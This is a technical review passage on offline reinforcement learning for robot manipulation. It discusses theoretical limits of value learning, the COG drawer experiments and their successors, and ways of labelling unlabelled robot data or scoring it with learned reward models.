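The bound above also assumes *Bellman completeness*. A class of Q-functions is complete if applying the Bellman update to any function in the class gives another function in the class. This condition is stronger than *realisability*, which requires only that the class contain the correct Q-function. Value learning needs the stronger condition because the network has to fit each of a series of intermediate estimates.

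A standard counterexample has two states and rewards of 0. The first state leads to the second, and the second leads to itself, so both true values are 0. The learner can represent only functions that give the first state the value w and the second 2w, which includes the true values at w = 0. The Bellman update sets the target to 2γw in both states, which the learner cannot represent unless w is 0. The least-squares fit to these targets makes the new w equal to 1.2γ times the old one. With γ = 0.9, w grows by 8% per round, so an initial value of 1 exceeds 2,000 after 100 rounds. More data would not help, since this calculation already uses the exact transitions.

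Although a larger model can usually fix a poor fit in supervised learning, Jiang and Xie point out that a larger function class can violate completeness more than a smaller one, because the Bellman update of each added function must also be in the class. A table that can store any value for any state is complete, but it can't join trajectories recorded as camera images, because two trajectories almost never contain exactly the same image.

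Foster, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2021) proved in *Offline Reinforcement Learning: Fundamental Barriers for Value Function Approximation* that some assumption beyond coverage and realisability is unavoidable. They construct tasks with two actions, a coverage ratio of at most 16 for every policy, and only two candidate Q-functions, which include the correct one for every policy. Any algorithm still needs a number of samples that grows at least as fast as the cube root of the number of states, which is enormous for camera images.

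The difficulty comes from *over-coverage*, Foster and colleagues' term for data that include states no policy can reach. These states create misleading correlations with the states that matter. Recordings from a real robot arm cannot contain unreachable states, but a second theorem covers data produced by policies. In that case, the number of samples required grows either with the number of states or exponentially with the coverage ratio or the horizon.

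Liu and colleagues showed in 2026 that adding completeness does not always help. They assume that the data cover only the good policy and that the class contains the correct Q-function for the best policy, but not necessarily for others. Their counterexample is a failed join. In a drawer version of it, the robot first pulls in one of two ways, each leading to its own large group of images. The recorded actions retrieve the object from one group but earn nothing from the other, where the unrecorded alternatives might earn 1 or lose 2.

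Some recordings show which image followed a pull, and others show where an image led. If there are enough images, none appears in both kinds of recording. The candidate Q-functions don't help either, because they all give these images the same value. The robot has to guess, and on average it loses about half a reward, even though K is at most 2. One remedy is to record until images repeat, which takes on the order of √N steps for N images. The robot could also use a small difference Δ in the immediate reward for the two pulls, which takes about 1/Δ² samples to detect.

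Liu and colleagues also identify conditions that make learning possible. One is a clear gap in value between the best action and the next best in every state. A robot arm rarely meets this condition, because two almost identical movements have almost identical values, so the paper adds a condition for continuous actions. Another condition is a penalty for departing from a reference policy. With this penalty, the number of samples needed for a shortfall of ε grows as 1/ε², compared with 1/ε⁴ in an earlier proof. The paper also gives the first such guarantee for CQL with function approximation, as earlier analyses covered only the tabular case.

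Keeping episodes whole, instead of splitting them into single steps, helps in some cases. *Trajectory Data Suffices for Statistically Efficient Learning in Offline RL* (2024) proves that complete episodes and good coverage are enough if the value of every policy is linear in known features. It leaves open whether the learning can be done in reasonable computing time. For more general classes of value functions, *Offline Reinforcement Learning: Role of State Aggregation and Trajectory Data* (Jia, Rakhlin and colleagues, 2024) proves that even estimating a policy's value from whole episodes can take exponentially many samples in the horizon, because the learner cannot distinguish states that have equal values but lead to different places.

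These are worst cases, built so that images carry no useful information about what follows. A picture of an open drawer does carry such information, and a network can use it. The drawer robot may therefore still succeed, but the theorems show that its success depends on visual regularities that neither the coverage ratio nor dataset size measures.

### When value learning beats cloning

Kumar, Hong and colleagues (2022), in *When Should We Prefer Offline Reinforcement Learning Over Behavioral Cloning?*, compare the two approaches for tasks in which the total return is at most 1, as with a single reward for success. With S states, N recorded steps and an effective horizon H = 1/(1 − γ), the bounds on the shortfall are, up to logarithmic factors:

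- cloning: (K − 1)H/2 + SH/N
- cautious offline reinforcement learning: √(KSH/N) + KSH/N

Here K is the coverage ratio for the best policy. The first term for cloning does not contain N, so more recordings of the same mixture do not reduce it. Both terms for reinforcement learning shrink towards zero as N grows. This difference is the main theoretical argument for value learning on the pooled drawer data, where much of the behaviour is useless for the task.

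If the data come from a perfect expert and the test matches the recordings, K is 1 and the advantage disappears. Kumar, Hong and colleagues prove that no offline method can then improve on cloning in the worst case, because the remaining errors occur in states missing from the data. But K exceeds 1 whenever the starting states change, even if every recorded action was perfect. For example, a drawer that was open in the task data may be closed in the test.

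Value learning can also have an advantage with near-perfect data if only a few states are *critical*, meaning that few actions there are good enough. An arm can approach an object along many paths, but it must close the gripper in the right place. Behavioural cloning trains the policy to copy every detail of the approach, while value learning allows any movement that leads to the grasp. The proof for this case assumes about one critical state per episode and data that cover all the relevant states well.

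Imperfect data can be better than expert data. If the recordings include mistakes and still cover the states that the best policy visits often, the bound for reinforcement learning grows with √H, compared with H for a clone trained on the same amount of expert data. At H = 100, these factors are 10 and 100, ignoring constants. The mistakes show the learner what happens off the expert's path and how to return to it.

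Kumar, Hong and colleagues tested this on three simulated tasks from the drawer project. The noisy dataset included failed attempts and was the same size as the expert dataset.

| Task | Cloning, expert data | CQL untuned, expert data | CQL tuned, expert data | CQL, noisy data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open, grasp | 33.2% | 22.8% | 51.9% | 92.4% |
| Close, open, grasp | 17.4% | 20.0% | 49.7% | 90.3% |
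| Pick, place, open, grasp | 14.5% | 12.3% | 23.5% | 85.7% |

Changing the data made a larger difference than changing the method. On expert data, CQL beat cloning on all three tasks only after tuning, which used only the recordings. Cloning also had an advantage, because its scores came from the best checkpoint found during training. Results on other tasks were mixed. In a large maze with expert data, cloning succeeded in 4.8% of attempts and CQL in none. On human demonstrations of opening a door with a simulated hand, cloning scored 86.3% and CQL 79.1%.

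## The drawer experiments of 2020

The theorems do not settle whether pictures of a real drawer are regular enough for value to pass from one set of recordings to another. Singh and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, tested this in October 2020 with an approach they called COG. They published it as *Chaining Behaviors from Data with Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Singh, Yu and colleagues, 2021). COG runs an existing algorithm, conservative Q-learning (CQL), on the pooled prior and task data, with a reward of 0 for every prior step.

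### Three versions of the test

All the experiments used a simulated or real WidowX, a low-cost robot arm. In the simplest experiment, the robot must put a small object into a container. Every task recording starts with the object already in the gripper, while the prior data contain attempts to pick it up. In the test, the robot must first pick the object up.

The simulated drawer task adds more skills and more ways to go wrong. The drawer with the object is always open at the start of the task data, and Singh and colleagues tested three other starts:

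- The drawer is closed, so the robot must open it and then grasp the object.
- An open upper drawer blocks the handle of the lower one, so the robot must close the upper drawer first.
- A bottle stands in front of the closed drawer, so the robot must pick it up, put it elsewhere, open the drawer and grasp the object. This chain of four skills is the longest in the study.

The real arm faced only the closed drawer.

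| | Placing, simulated | Drawer, simulated | Drawer, real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior data | 10,000 grasp attempts | 1.5 million steps | 80,000 steps, 20 hours |
| Task data | 5,000 placing attempts | 300,000 steps | 80,000 steps, 34 hours |
| Image width in pixels | 48 | 48 | 64 |
| Steps allowed in the test | 40 | 80 | 35 |

Short programs, or scripts, produced all of these recordings. A script received the approximate position of a handle or an object, moved the gripper there, and then pulled, pushed or grasped. Random noise in every action varied the movements and made many attempts fail. In the simulated drawer scene, the scripts also picked up loose objects, with about 70% success, and put them down at random places, sometimes in front of the drawer. The learned policy did not receive the positions given to the scripts and had to find the handle in the image.

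The network was small, with five alternating convolution and pooling layers followed by three fully connected ones. Training began with 10,000 steps of behavioural cloning to give the policy a sensible starting point. To save time, Singh and colleagues estimated CQL's penalty from one sampled action instead of the usual ten.

### Success rates in simulation

The figures below are averages over three training runs, with 250 test episodes for each. The two starts marked "familiar" also occur in the task data.

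| Start | COG | CQL, task data only | Cloning, then CQL | Cloning, all data | Cloning, selected successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object in gripper (familiar) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| Object not yet picked up | 0.96 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Drawer open (familiar) | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.63 | 0.82 |
| Drawer closed | 0.68 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.23 | 0.27 |
| Blocked by upper drawer | 0.78 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.34 | 0.35 |
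| Blocked by bottle | 0.76 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.22 | 0.25 |

Without the prior data, CQL learned the original task almost perfectly but failed every time from a new starting condition. COG's success therefore depends on the prior data, and the network did not simply generalise from open drawers to closed ones.

The policy that first cloned the prior data and then trained with CQL on the task data failed in the same way. Singh and colleagues attribute this to *catastrophic forgetting*, in which new training overwrites what a network learned earlier. The value calculation suggests another reason. Value can pass from a grasp to an opening only if the learner updates on both kinds of step while it is learning values, but this policy had stopped training on the drawer-opening steps by the time it received rewards.

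Cloning all the data did somewhat better from the new drawer starts, with success rates of 22–34%. Because the clone chooses its actions partly at random, it sometimes performs the right skills in the right order. Singh and colleagues think it usually fails because it does not distinguish behaviour that helps with the task from competent behaviour that is useless at that moment. Picking up an object from the table, for example, helps only if that object blocks the drawer.

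A further baseline cloned only successful recordings, selected by hand. Singh and colleagues included it to estimate the best result that any selective form of cloning could achieve. The selection must have included drawer openings from the prior data, since the task data contain none and the clone still retrieved the object from a closed drawer in 27% of episodes. Removing the failures raised its success with an open drawer from 63% to 82% but made little difference from the new starts. (The paper's text describes this clone as unable to complete the new task, which is too strong for the simulated results.)

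The last comparison was with soft actor-critic, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm without CQL's penalty. It never succeeded, even from the familiar starts, and its training diverged. Both results would be expected if overestimates for actions missing from the data were corrupting its learned values.

If grasps succeed as often after the robot opens the drawer as when the drawer starts open, COG's policy got the drawer ready in roughly 69% (0.68/0.98) of the episodes that began with it closed. By the same estimate, the clone of all the data did so in 37% and the clone of selected successes in 33%. Under this assumption, nearly all of COG's failures came before the grasp. If grasps were harder after an opening, some of those failures occurred in the handoff from opening to grasping instead.

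COG did better with a blocked drawer than with one that was merely closed, although the blocked starts require more skills. The standard deviations across the three runs were 0.07 to 0.09, so a gap of 0.10 or less could easily be due to chance. The results are too noisy to show how success changes with the number of skills.

### Practice on the whole task

Singh and colleagues also let the simulated robot practise from the new starts after offline training. Its success rate from each of the three rose above 90% after a further 500 to 4,000 episodes. They did not try this on the real arm, but they estimate that it could collect 3,000 episodes a day without supervision, so the same amount of practice would take between 4 and 32 hours.

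For comparison, the COG paper also trained a cloned policy further with soft actor-critic. From a closed drawer, the policy's success rate first dropped to zero, because the algorithm began with an untrained Q-function and updated the policy to maximise its values. From the blocked starts, the policy still performed badly after more than 5,000 episodes. COG, by contrast, began with a Q-function that already gave useful values to opening the drawer and clearing the bottle.

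The relevant measure of compositional generalisation is the 68–78% achieved before practice, when the robot had only separate recordings to learn from. The 90% figure came after practice, when its data also contained complete runs from closed drawer to retrieved object.

### Eight trials on the real arm

In the real-robot experiment, the prior data contained only drawer openings and closings, and the task data contained about 4,000 attempts to grasp the object from an open drawer. Collecting both datasets took 54 hours of robot time. Starting with the drawer closed, the learned policy retrieved the object in seven of eight trials, while a policy trained to imitate selected successes never did.

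Eight trials leave a wide range of possible success rates. The exact 95% confidence interval starts at the rate p for which seven or more successes would occur only 2.5% of the time:

8p⁷(1 − p) + p⁸ = 0.025, which gives p ≈ 0.47

It ends at the rate for which seven or fewer would occur only 2.5% of the time:

1 − p⁸ = 0.025, which gives p ≈ 0.997

The result is therefore compatible with a failure rate anywhere from almost zero to half. The evidence that COG outperforms cloning is much stronger. If the clone also had eight trials, its interval runs from 0 to 37% and does not overlap with COG's. But each interval covers only chance variation between trials of one trained policy, not the effect of retraining or using another drawer.

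The paper's main text and appendix give different success rates for the scripts. For the real grasping script, the main text gives about 50% and the appendix 30%, so the task data may contain 2,000 successful grasps or only 1,200. For the simulated grasps in the placing task, the figures are about 40% and 50%. Neither discrepancy undermines the comparison with cloning, but the one for the real grasping script makes it harder to tell how much successful data the method needs.

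### What made the join easier

The return to the starting pose at the end of each drawer script probably helped, as Singh and colleagues believe, and the robot's controls made it unusually easy to learn. A single number in the action triggers the entire movement, so the policy only had to learn when to issue that command, not how to let go of the handle, back away and line up for a grasp. Singh and colleagues report no run without the return movement, so it is unclear how much of the success depended on it.

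The recordings and the tests also took place in the same scene. The drawer was never closed in the task data, but the prior data showed the same arm opening it many times. This setup cleanly tests a new order of skills because nothing else changes. It gives no evidence that the robot could open an unfamiliar drawer and then continue with a familiar grasp.

The researchers wrote scripts for exactly the skills that the tests would require. The simulated prior data contained distractions, including objects that the scripts had put in the way, but they also contained many examples of every missing skill. A laboratory that pools its old recordings cannot be sure of having such examples. The data were still unlabelled, as the problem demands, and Singh and colleagues gave every prior step a reward of 0, a rule they themselves call naive.

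A less visible advantage was the choice of when to stop training. Singh and colleagues trained each simulated policy until its success rate levelled off, which they could know only by running it. Someone with nothing but recordings would have to stop without this information. Kumar, Singh and colleagues (2021), in *A Workflow for Offline Model-Free Robotic Reinforcement Learning*, show how costly a bad guess can be. They trained CQL on 200 recordings of a real WidowX picking up and placing an object, then tested the policy at four points in training:

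| Training epochs | 50 | 75 | 100 | 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CQL | 7/9 | 4/9 | 4/9 | 2/9 |
| CQL with regularisation | 3/9 | 8/9 | 7/9 | 7/9 |

The policy became worse the longer ordinary CQL trained. The workflow uses the average Q-value of the recorded actions as a warning sign, since it can be calculated without trials on the robot. If this average rises and then falls, the workflow recommends using the policy from around the peak, which was epoch 50 here. The regularisation in the lower row limits how much detail the Q-function can retain about each image. It kept the Q-values steady and made the stopping point matter less.

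The same study re-ran CQL in both of COG's simulated environments with between 50 and 10,000 recordings. The rise and fall in Q-values was clearest with 50 or 100 recordings, and the stopping rule picked policies close to the best in each run. So researchers can choose a good policy without test feedback, at least where this rule works.

### Would a better clone have closed the gap?

The cloned policies of 2020 were weak by later standards. They predate *diffusion policies*, which produce actions by gradually removing noise from random numbers and can represent several distinct behaviours in the same situation. They also predate *vision-language-action models* (VLAs), large models that turn images and a written instruction into robot actions. A modern cloned policy would probably grasp better than the 2020 one, which had a 63% success rate with the drawer already open.

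It is less clear that a modern behaviour-cloned policy would open the drawer at the right time. It would copy the pooled recordings more faithfully, including the useless behaviour in them. An instruction could specify which behaviour to choose, but the drawer policy received none.

The re-runs do not settle this. In 2022, Kumar, Hong and colleagues found that cloning still did poorly on the drawer tasks with a larger network. But their expert recordings show the whole task from start to finish, with the failures removed, so the poor score is evidence about how cloning handles long tasks and small errors. Neither that score nor CQL's much better score on noisy data is evidence about stitching. The re-runs also come from the same Berkeley group, and none compares COG with a diffusion policy or a VLA on the original separate recordings.

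### New objects and new kitchens

The most direct successor on real robots is PTR, which Kumar, Singh and colleagues (2022) describe in *Pre-Training for Robots*. Like COG, PTR uses CQL, but it trains in two stages. It first trains on many demonstrations by human operators, mostly from the Bridge Dataset of toy-kitchen tasks, and then on a mixture of these and 10 to 15 demonstrations of the new task. COG trains on all the data together from the start, and the study includes this approach as a baseline with the same network as PTR.

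| Test | PTR | COG | Cloning, all data together | Cloning in two stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening an unseen door | 12/20 | 5/20 | 7/20 | 10/20 |
| Four tasks in an unseen kitchen, total | 23/50 | 7/50 | 8/50 | 6/50 |

COG had no advantage over cloning here, partly because the data consist of successful human demonstrations, with few of the failures and distractions that hurt the cloned policies in the drawer scene. PTR did clearly better in the new kitchen, though its lead over two-stage cloning on the door is too small to mean much with 20 trials.

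Greater expressiveness alone did not close the gap between cloning and PTR in the kitchen tests. Behavior Transformer, which is designed to represent several behaviours at once, succeeded in 1 of 50 attempts, and a clone that predicts the parts of an action one after another succeeded in 9. Neither is a diffusion policy, so these results are only a hint about how stronger clones would perform.

Kumar and colleagues checked that PTR's advantage came from its values by training another clone that gave more weight to recorded actions with high Q-values under PTR. On the task of putting a cucumber in a pot, success rose from none of ten attempts to five, the same as PTR. Ordinary clones tended to close the gripper too early or in slightly the wrong place, and the Q-values showed that these were the moments that mattered.

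None of these real-robot tests requires a new sequence of skills. In each, the robot performs one kind of task with a new object, door or kitchen, and demonstrations show that task from start to finish. A simulated test of PTR with two objects and two bins is closer to the drawer problem. The prior data showed the robot putting one object into a bin, and the new task was to sort both. PTR succeeded in 17% of attempts, COG in 8% and the clones in 5–7%. But five demonstrations showed the complete task, so the robot did not have to discover the sequence from separate recordings.

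### New sequences on real robots

Other successors do try to join skills across recordings, usually with an image of the desired result in place of a reward. *Actionable Models* (Chebotar, Hausman and colleagues, 2021) treats every image in a dataset as a possible goal, which creates a difficulty that COG did not have. If the learner pairs each recording only with goals reached in that recording, it never learns that opening a drawer in one recording can be a step towards retrieving an object in another.

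Chebotar and colleagues therefore also pair recordings with goals from elsewhere in the dataset. When a recording stops short of such a goal, they use the learner's value estimate at the last state in place of a reward. Opening a drawer can then gain value from a grasp in another recording. They report that this chaining considerably improved performance on longer tasks, and that the method learned a variety of skills on real robots.

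*Latent Plans for Task-Agnostic Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Rosete-Beas, Mees and colleagues, 2022) combines cloning with value learning. A cloned policy learns to carry out short behaviours, each represented by a compact code, and CQL learns which code to choose next, so it plans over a few behaviours instead of hundreds of small movements. The method produced skill combinations absent from the data, and a single policy performed 25 tasks on a real arm better than either cloning or offline reinforcement learning alone. But the training data were continuous "play", in which a person operates the arm without a fixed task, so they contain natural transitions between skills that are missing from the scripted drawer data.

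The closest real-robot counterpart to the drawer test gave a much less encouraging result. In *Planning to Practice*, Fang, Yin and colleagues (2022) collected 2,344 recordings of a Sawyer arm performing short actions, such as opening a drawer or sliding an object. They then set three tasks that required new sequences, such as moving a can out of the way before opening the drawer behind it. They trained the policy with implicit Q-learning and gave it an image of the finished task.

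| Real-robot task | Final image only | With planned intermediate images | After practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0% | 12.5% | 62.5% |
| B | 0% | 75% | 100% |
| C | 0% | 25% | 50% |

Value learning alone never completed a sequence. The policy became useful only when a separate planner generated intermediate images for it to reach one at a time, and it improved further after about 10,000 steps of practice on each task. The success rates are all multiples of one eighth, which suggests very few trials per task, but three scores of zero are still hard to reconcile with seven successes out of eight in the drawer experiment.

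The experiments differ in too many ways to identify one cause. Fang and colleagues used a different learning algorithm, goal images instead of a task reward, human operators, and a scene in which objects changed position. Their explanation is that the learner struggles to work out which early actions led to the result of a long task, and that the policy may perform each skill well alone but still fail at the handoff. Practice lets the robot learn directly from the handoff states. *NEEDLEWORK* (2026) instead rewrites the recordings so that they connect.

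## Learning from data without reward labels

Singh and colleagues gave their prior data a reward of 0, which was correct because none of those recordings showed the arm taking the object out of the drawer. But when a laboratory pools years of old recordings, some may show what the new task requires, and labelling them all 0 would count those successes as failures. The two main ways to handle missing rewards are to fill them in, with zeros or a model's predictions, or to drop the task reward and train the robot to reach any state in the recordings.

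### When a success counts as zero

Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *How to Leverage Unlabeled Data in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, studied what happens when data that contain successes are given a reward of 0 wherever labels are missing (the zero rule). If a step has a true reward r and a fraction f of its recordings have labels, its average reward in the training data is f × r.

This can be harmless. In the five-state drawer example, suppose the prior data contain as many successful lifts (G → L) as the task data. The average reward for lifting falls from 1 to 0.5 and every value halves, with V(O) dropping from 0.9 to 0.45 and V(C) from 0.729 to 0.36. Their order stays the same, so the robot behaves as before. More generally, the false zeros do no harm if the labelled and unlabelled data have the same distribution, because f is then the same everywhere.

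Plain Q-learning can choose the worse action when f differs between alternatives. Suppose the robot can grasp the object from above, which always works, or from the side, which works 40% of the time, and each attempt ends the episode. The recordings contain four grasps from above for every grasp from the side, but three of those four come from the prior data and are given a reward of 0. The learned value of grasping from above is then 0.25, against 0.4 for the side. Plain Q-learning therefore picks the side, and success falls from 100% to 40%.

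CQL can correct this mistake because its penalty favours common actions. By the earlier formula for a table of Q-values, the grasp from above regains the higher value once the penalty weight α exceeds 0.08. Yu and colleagues explain their results similarly, arguing that good unlabelled data improve the mixture of behaviour that a cautious method stays close to, even when the labels are wrong.

A larger dataset also reduces sampling error, the error from having too few recordings. In the paper's bound, this error grows with the square of the effective horizon H, while the bias from false zero rewards grows only linearly. Long tasks with few labelled recordings therefore benefit most from the added data. But the proof assumes that the pooled data contain every action in every state, so it does not cover datasets that lack a handoff between skills.

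To reduce the bias, Yu and colleagues reweight the unlabelled steps. Each step gets a weight between 0 and 1 that rises with its conservative Q-value, measured against a chosen percentile of the Q-values in the labelled data. This favours steps that the learned policy is likely to use, but it could also weaken a chain. In the five-state example, the two drawer-opening steps have values of 0.729 and 0.81, below both steps in the task data (0.9 and 1), because they come earlier. A strict cut-off at the median would discard them and break the chain, whereas a gradual weight only reduces their influence.

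### How the zero rule performed

All the experiments were in simulation. The most relevant ones use Meta-World, a benchmark for robot arms. For each of four tasks, the learner had labelled data for that task and unlabelled data from the other three. The table gives success rates, and its second column gives the share of unlabelled data that succeeded at the task.

| Task | Successes in unlabelled data | Labelled data only | Zero labels | Zero labels, reweighted | Predicted rewards | True rewards |
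|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open door | 47.4% | 14.5% | 51.9% | 61.3% | 0.0% | 34.3% |
| Close door | 99.2% | 4.0% | 12.3% | 54.0% | 99.3% | 48.3% |
| Open drawer | 0.1% | 16.0% | 61.8% | 73.5% | 13.3% | 55.1% |
| Close drawer | 91.6% | 99.0% | 99.6% | 99.3% | 50.3% | 98.8% |
| Average | 59.5% | 33.4% | 56.4% | 71.2% | 41.0% | 59.4% |

(The paper's list of success shares prints "drawer open" twice. The order of the tasks suggests that the 47.4% belongs to opening the door.)

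Yu and colleagues stress that about 60% of the unlabelled data succeeded, so more than half of the zeros were wrong, but the share varied widely by task. Most of the successes belong to the two closing tasks, because recordings of other tasks usually start with the door or drawer already closed. Almost every zero was correct for opening the drawer, as in the 2020 experiment, but almost every zero was wrong for closing the door, where the rule did badly without reweighting. The best evidence that the rule tolerates false zeros is door opening, where nearly half the data were successes and the rule still raised success from 14.5% to 51.9%, though the 95% interval is 25 points either way.

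Correct labels are not enough if the data contain little useful behaviour. When the researchers filtered the shared data so that only 5% were successes, nearly every zero label was correct, but average success fell to 21.4%. When 90% were successes, average success was 57.4%, even though most of the zero labels were false. Filtering also changes the amount of data, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the proportion of successes.

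The data for the maze tasks comprised 10,000 labelled steps of expert walking by a simulated four-legged robot and a large unlabelled set of other walks. Adding the unlabelled walks with zero rewards raised the robot's score from 17.2 to 82.7 out of 100 in a medium maze and from 0.7 to 33.1 in a large one. Reweighting raised the large-maze score further, to 47.1, so it did not destroy the joins between walks in this maze. On ten simulated lifting and placing tasks with camera images, average success rose from 60.8% to 67.3% with zero rewards and to 75.0% with reweighting.

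Labelling the extra data with zero reward fails when those data add bias but little else. For a simulated hopping robot with mediocre labelled data, adding a million steps of random movement cut the score from 28.7 to 9.9. The size of the unlabelled set also matters. With random labelled data and only 10,000 unlabelled expert steps, zero-reward labels gave a score of 10.0, compared with 71.9 for true rewards. With a million expert steps, the scores were 97.0 and 102.8 respectively.

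### Predicting the missing rewards

Another option is to train a model on the labelled rewards and use it to predict the missing ones, instead of setting them to zero. The model can predict rewards that are too high or too low, whereas a zero is never too high when rewards cannot be negative. Training a policy to maximise reward steers it towards states where the model's predictions are too high. For example, if the model gives a reward of 0.8 to a picture of a dark box in front of the closed drawer, the policy will learn to put a box there. Yu and colleagues suggest that this is why predicted rewards did worse than zeros in most of their tests.

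Hu, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *The Provable Benefits of Unsupervised Data Sharing for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, defend prediction, with a correction. They train ten reward models and label each step with

max(μ − kσ, 0)

where μ is the average prediction, σ is the spread between models and k sets the amount of caution. With k = 2, a familiar-looking success with μ = 0.8 and σ = 0.1 gets a reward of 0.6. An unfamiliar picture with μ = 0.5 and σ = 0.4 gets 0. When labelled data are scarce or very different from the unlabelled data, the method therefore turns into the zero rule.

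On the same four Meta-World tasks, but with IQL instead of CQL, Hu and colleagues report average scores (not success rates) of 57.2 for zero labels, 105.5 for plain prediction and 119.1 for cautious prediction. Plain prediction beat zero labels here, whereas Yu and colleagues found the reverse, so the better choice seems to depend on the learning algorithm and the dataset. In both studies, zero labels did badly and prediction did well on the door-closing task. The studies disagree about good unlabelled data. For the hopping robot, with random labelled data and 100,000 unlabelled expert steps, zero labels scored 81.8 in the tests by Yu and colleagues. In a similar test by Hu and colleagues, zero labels scored 4.3 and plain prediction 84.7.

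Hu and colleagues' theory separates error about how the robot's surroundings respond to its actions from error in the reward. More unlabelled recordings reduce the first error because they show what actions do. The reward error depends only on the labelled data, since unlabelled recordings don't show which outcomes count as success. Ten thousand more recordings of drawers opening would help the robot open drawers but not recognise a retrieved object. *Semi-pessimistic Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) builds on a similar idea by placing a lower bound on the reward instead of on the Q-function.

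Optimistic reward estimates make sense if the robot can practise. In *Leveraging Skills from Unlabeled Prior Data for Efficient Online Exploration*, Wilcoxson, Li and colleagues (2024) label old recordings with deliberately high reward estimates, so that a simulated robot goes to unfamiliar places and checks them. If an estimate is wrong, the robot wastes a trip but can then correct the estimate. An offline learner can't check, so the error stays in its learned values.

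### Treating every recorded state as a goal

Other methods need no task reward. They train a goal-conditioned Q-function, Q(s, a, g), which estimates how likely the robot is to reach goal g after taking action a in state s. *Hindsight relabelling* produces the training examples. For the recording C → H → O, in which the arm opens the drawer, it works like this:

1. Cut the recording at some point, say at O.
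2. Treat the state at the cut as the goal, as if the arm had been trying to reach it all along.
3. Give the step that arrives there a reward of 1 and the earlier steps 0.
4. Train the Q-function on these steps, with an image of O as an extra input.

Cutting a recording at an intermediate state H makes H a second goal. A 30-step recording contains 465 pairs of a state and a later state, and the actions between each pair are a correct example of how to get from the first to the second. Failed attempts are also useful, because a pull that slips off the handle without opening the drawer still shows how to reach the gripper's final position.

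Every example is now a success, so a Q-function that gives every action a value of 1 fits the data well but is useless for choosing between actions. Chebotar and colleagues' *Actionable Models* therefore creates artificial failures. For each recorded step, it samples an unrecorded action, favouring those with high Q-values, and trains that action's value towards 0. It excludes actions very close to the recorded one. This has much the same effect as CQL's penalty and the same drawback, since it also lowers the value of unrecorded actions that would bridge two recordings.

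As noted in the previous section, relabelling also removes the link between recordings, because each recording trains the Q-function only for goals reached within it. In the five-state example, the opening recording trains it only for goals H and O, and the grasp recording only for G and L.

*Goal chaining* restores the link by also assigning recordings random goals from the whole dataset. If the opening recording gets the goal L, its final reward is the learner's current estimate of reaching L from O. If the grasp recordings have already set that estimate to 0.9, ordinary updates give H a value of 0.81 and C a value of 0.729, the same values as with a task reward. If no recording leads from O to L, the artificial failures keep the estimate low. The formula strictly requires the two recordings to share both a state and an action, but Chebotar and colleagues point out that an approximate match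 can be enough for a neural network.

### Seven arms and 800,000 episodes

Chebotar and colleagues first tested chaining in simulation, with an arm that had to pick up an object and place it in a fixture. They cut each recording into a grasping half and a placing half and shuffled the halves. The robot learned the whole task from these halves with chaining, but its performance dropped sharply without it. The test resembles the drawer problem but is easier, because each grasping half ends exactly where some placing half begins, a setting the researchers call "ideal" for chaining.

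Their real data came from an earlier project in which seven KUKA arms had practised 12 grasping and placing tasks, for a total of more than six months of robot time. Success rates in those data ranged from 5% to 55%, depending on the task. The researchers trained one policy on all the recordings and tested it on three skills, with 50 trials each:

- In *instance grasping*, the robot picks a particular object from up to eight on a table. This was its best skill, and a single episode can show all of it.
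- In *rearrangement*, it moves one or two objects to within 5 cm of their positions in the goal image. Moving two objects may take more than one episode's worth of behaviour.
- In *container placing*, it picks up an object and puts it on a plate or in another container. This was the hardest skill and the one most likely to need parts of several episodes.

Container placing succeeded in 66% of trials with goal chaining and 8% without it. Ordinary Q-learning with hindsight relabelling but no artificial failures scored 0% on all three skills.

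The drop from 66% to 8% is strong evidence that goals from other episodes helped on real robots, but weaker evidence that the robots combined skills in a new order. The old data included pick-and-place tasks, so some episodes may have shown an object going from the table into a container. In the drawer data, by contrast, no recording contained the whole sequence. Actionable Models was also limited to shorter tasks and could not move a large number of objects in one episode.

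### What a person has to supply

Before training with a task reward, somebody has to define success and provide some labelled examples of it. Each new task requires a new reward and further training. After training, the robot needs no further input at test time. The reward can also leave out details that don't matter, such as where the arm ends up once the object is out of the drawer.

A goal-conditioned policy needs no labels and can attempt many tasks without retraining, but someone has to give it a picture of the desired result each time. Chebotar and colleagues made these pictures by placing the objects in their final positions, photographing them with the robot's camera and then moving everything back. For the drawer, this would mean taking the object out, photographing it, putting it back and closing the drawer. The picture has to match the current scene, and it cannot express an instruction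 such as "pick up any bottle".

Goal-based training can be combined with task rewards. Chebotar and colleagues fine-tuned their goal-trained network on fewer than 10,000 episodes with task rewards. Its success rates at grasping a particular box, banana and milk carton rose to 27%, 20% and 20%, respectively. Training from scratch on the same rewards gave 0%, 4% and 1%.

### Models that score robot video

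Most of the methods above date from 2021 to 2023. Recent work increasingly labels robot video with a vision-language model, which processes images and text together. A person writes an instruction, and the model estimates the robot's progress in following it, usually on a scale from 0 to 1. Zhang, Wu and colleagues survey dozens of such models in *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* (2026) and find that most take the goal as text.

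In *Robometer*, Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) trained a reward model on over a million recordings from 21 kinds of robot and from people. In successful recordings, the target for each frame is the fraction of the recording's time that has passed. Failed recordings have no such target, so the model learns from them by comparing two videos and predicting which one shows the task done better. The researchers also play parts of successful videos backwards to create examples of lost progress. In new scenes, Robometer's ranking of failed, partial and successful attempts correlated at 0.64 with the true order. *TOPReward* (2026) uses the probability that an existing model assigns to the task being complete, so it needs no reward training. Its correlation on the same test was 0.13.

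Elapsed time is an easy label to obtain, and *Large Reward Models* (2026) uses frame order as a label across 24 data sources. But time also passes when a robot is stuck, and *Yuheng* (2026) reports that models trained on time alone overestimate progress during stalled or backward movement. It instead compares the video with reference images of key stages.

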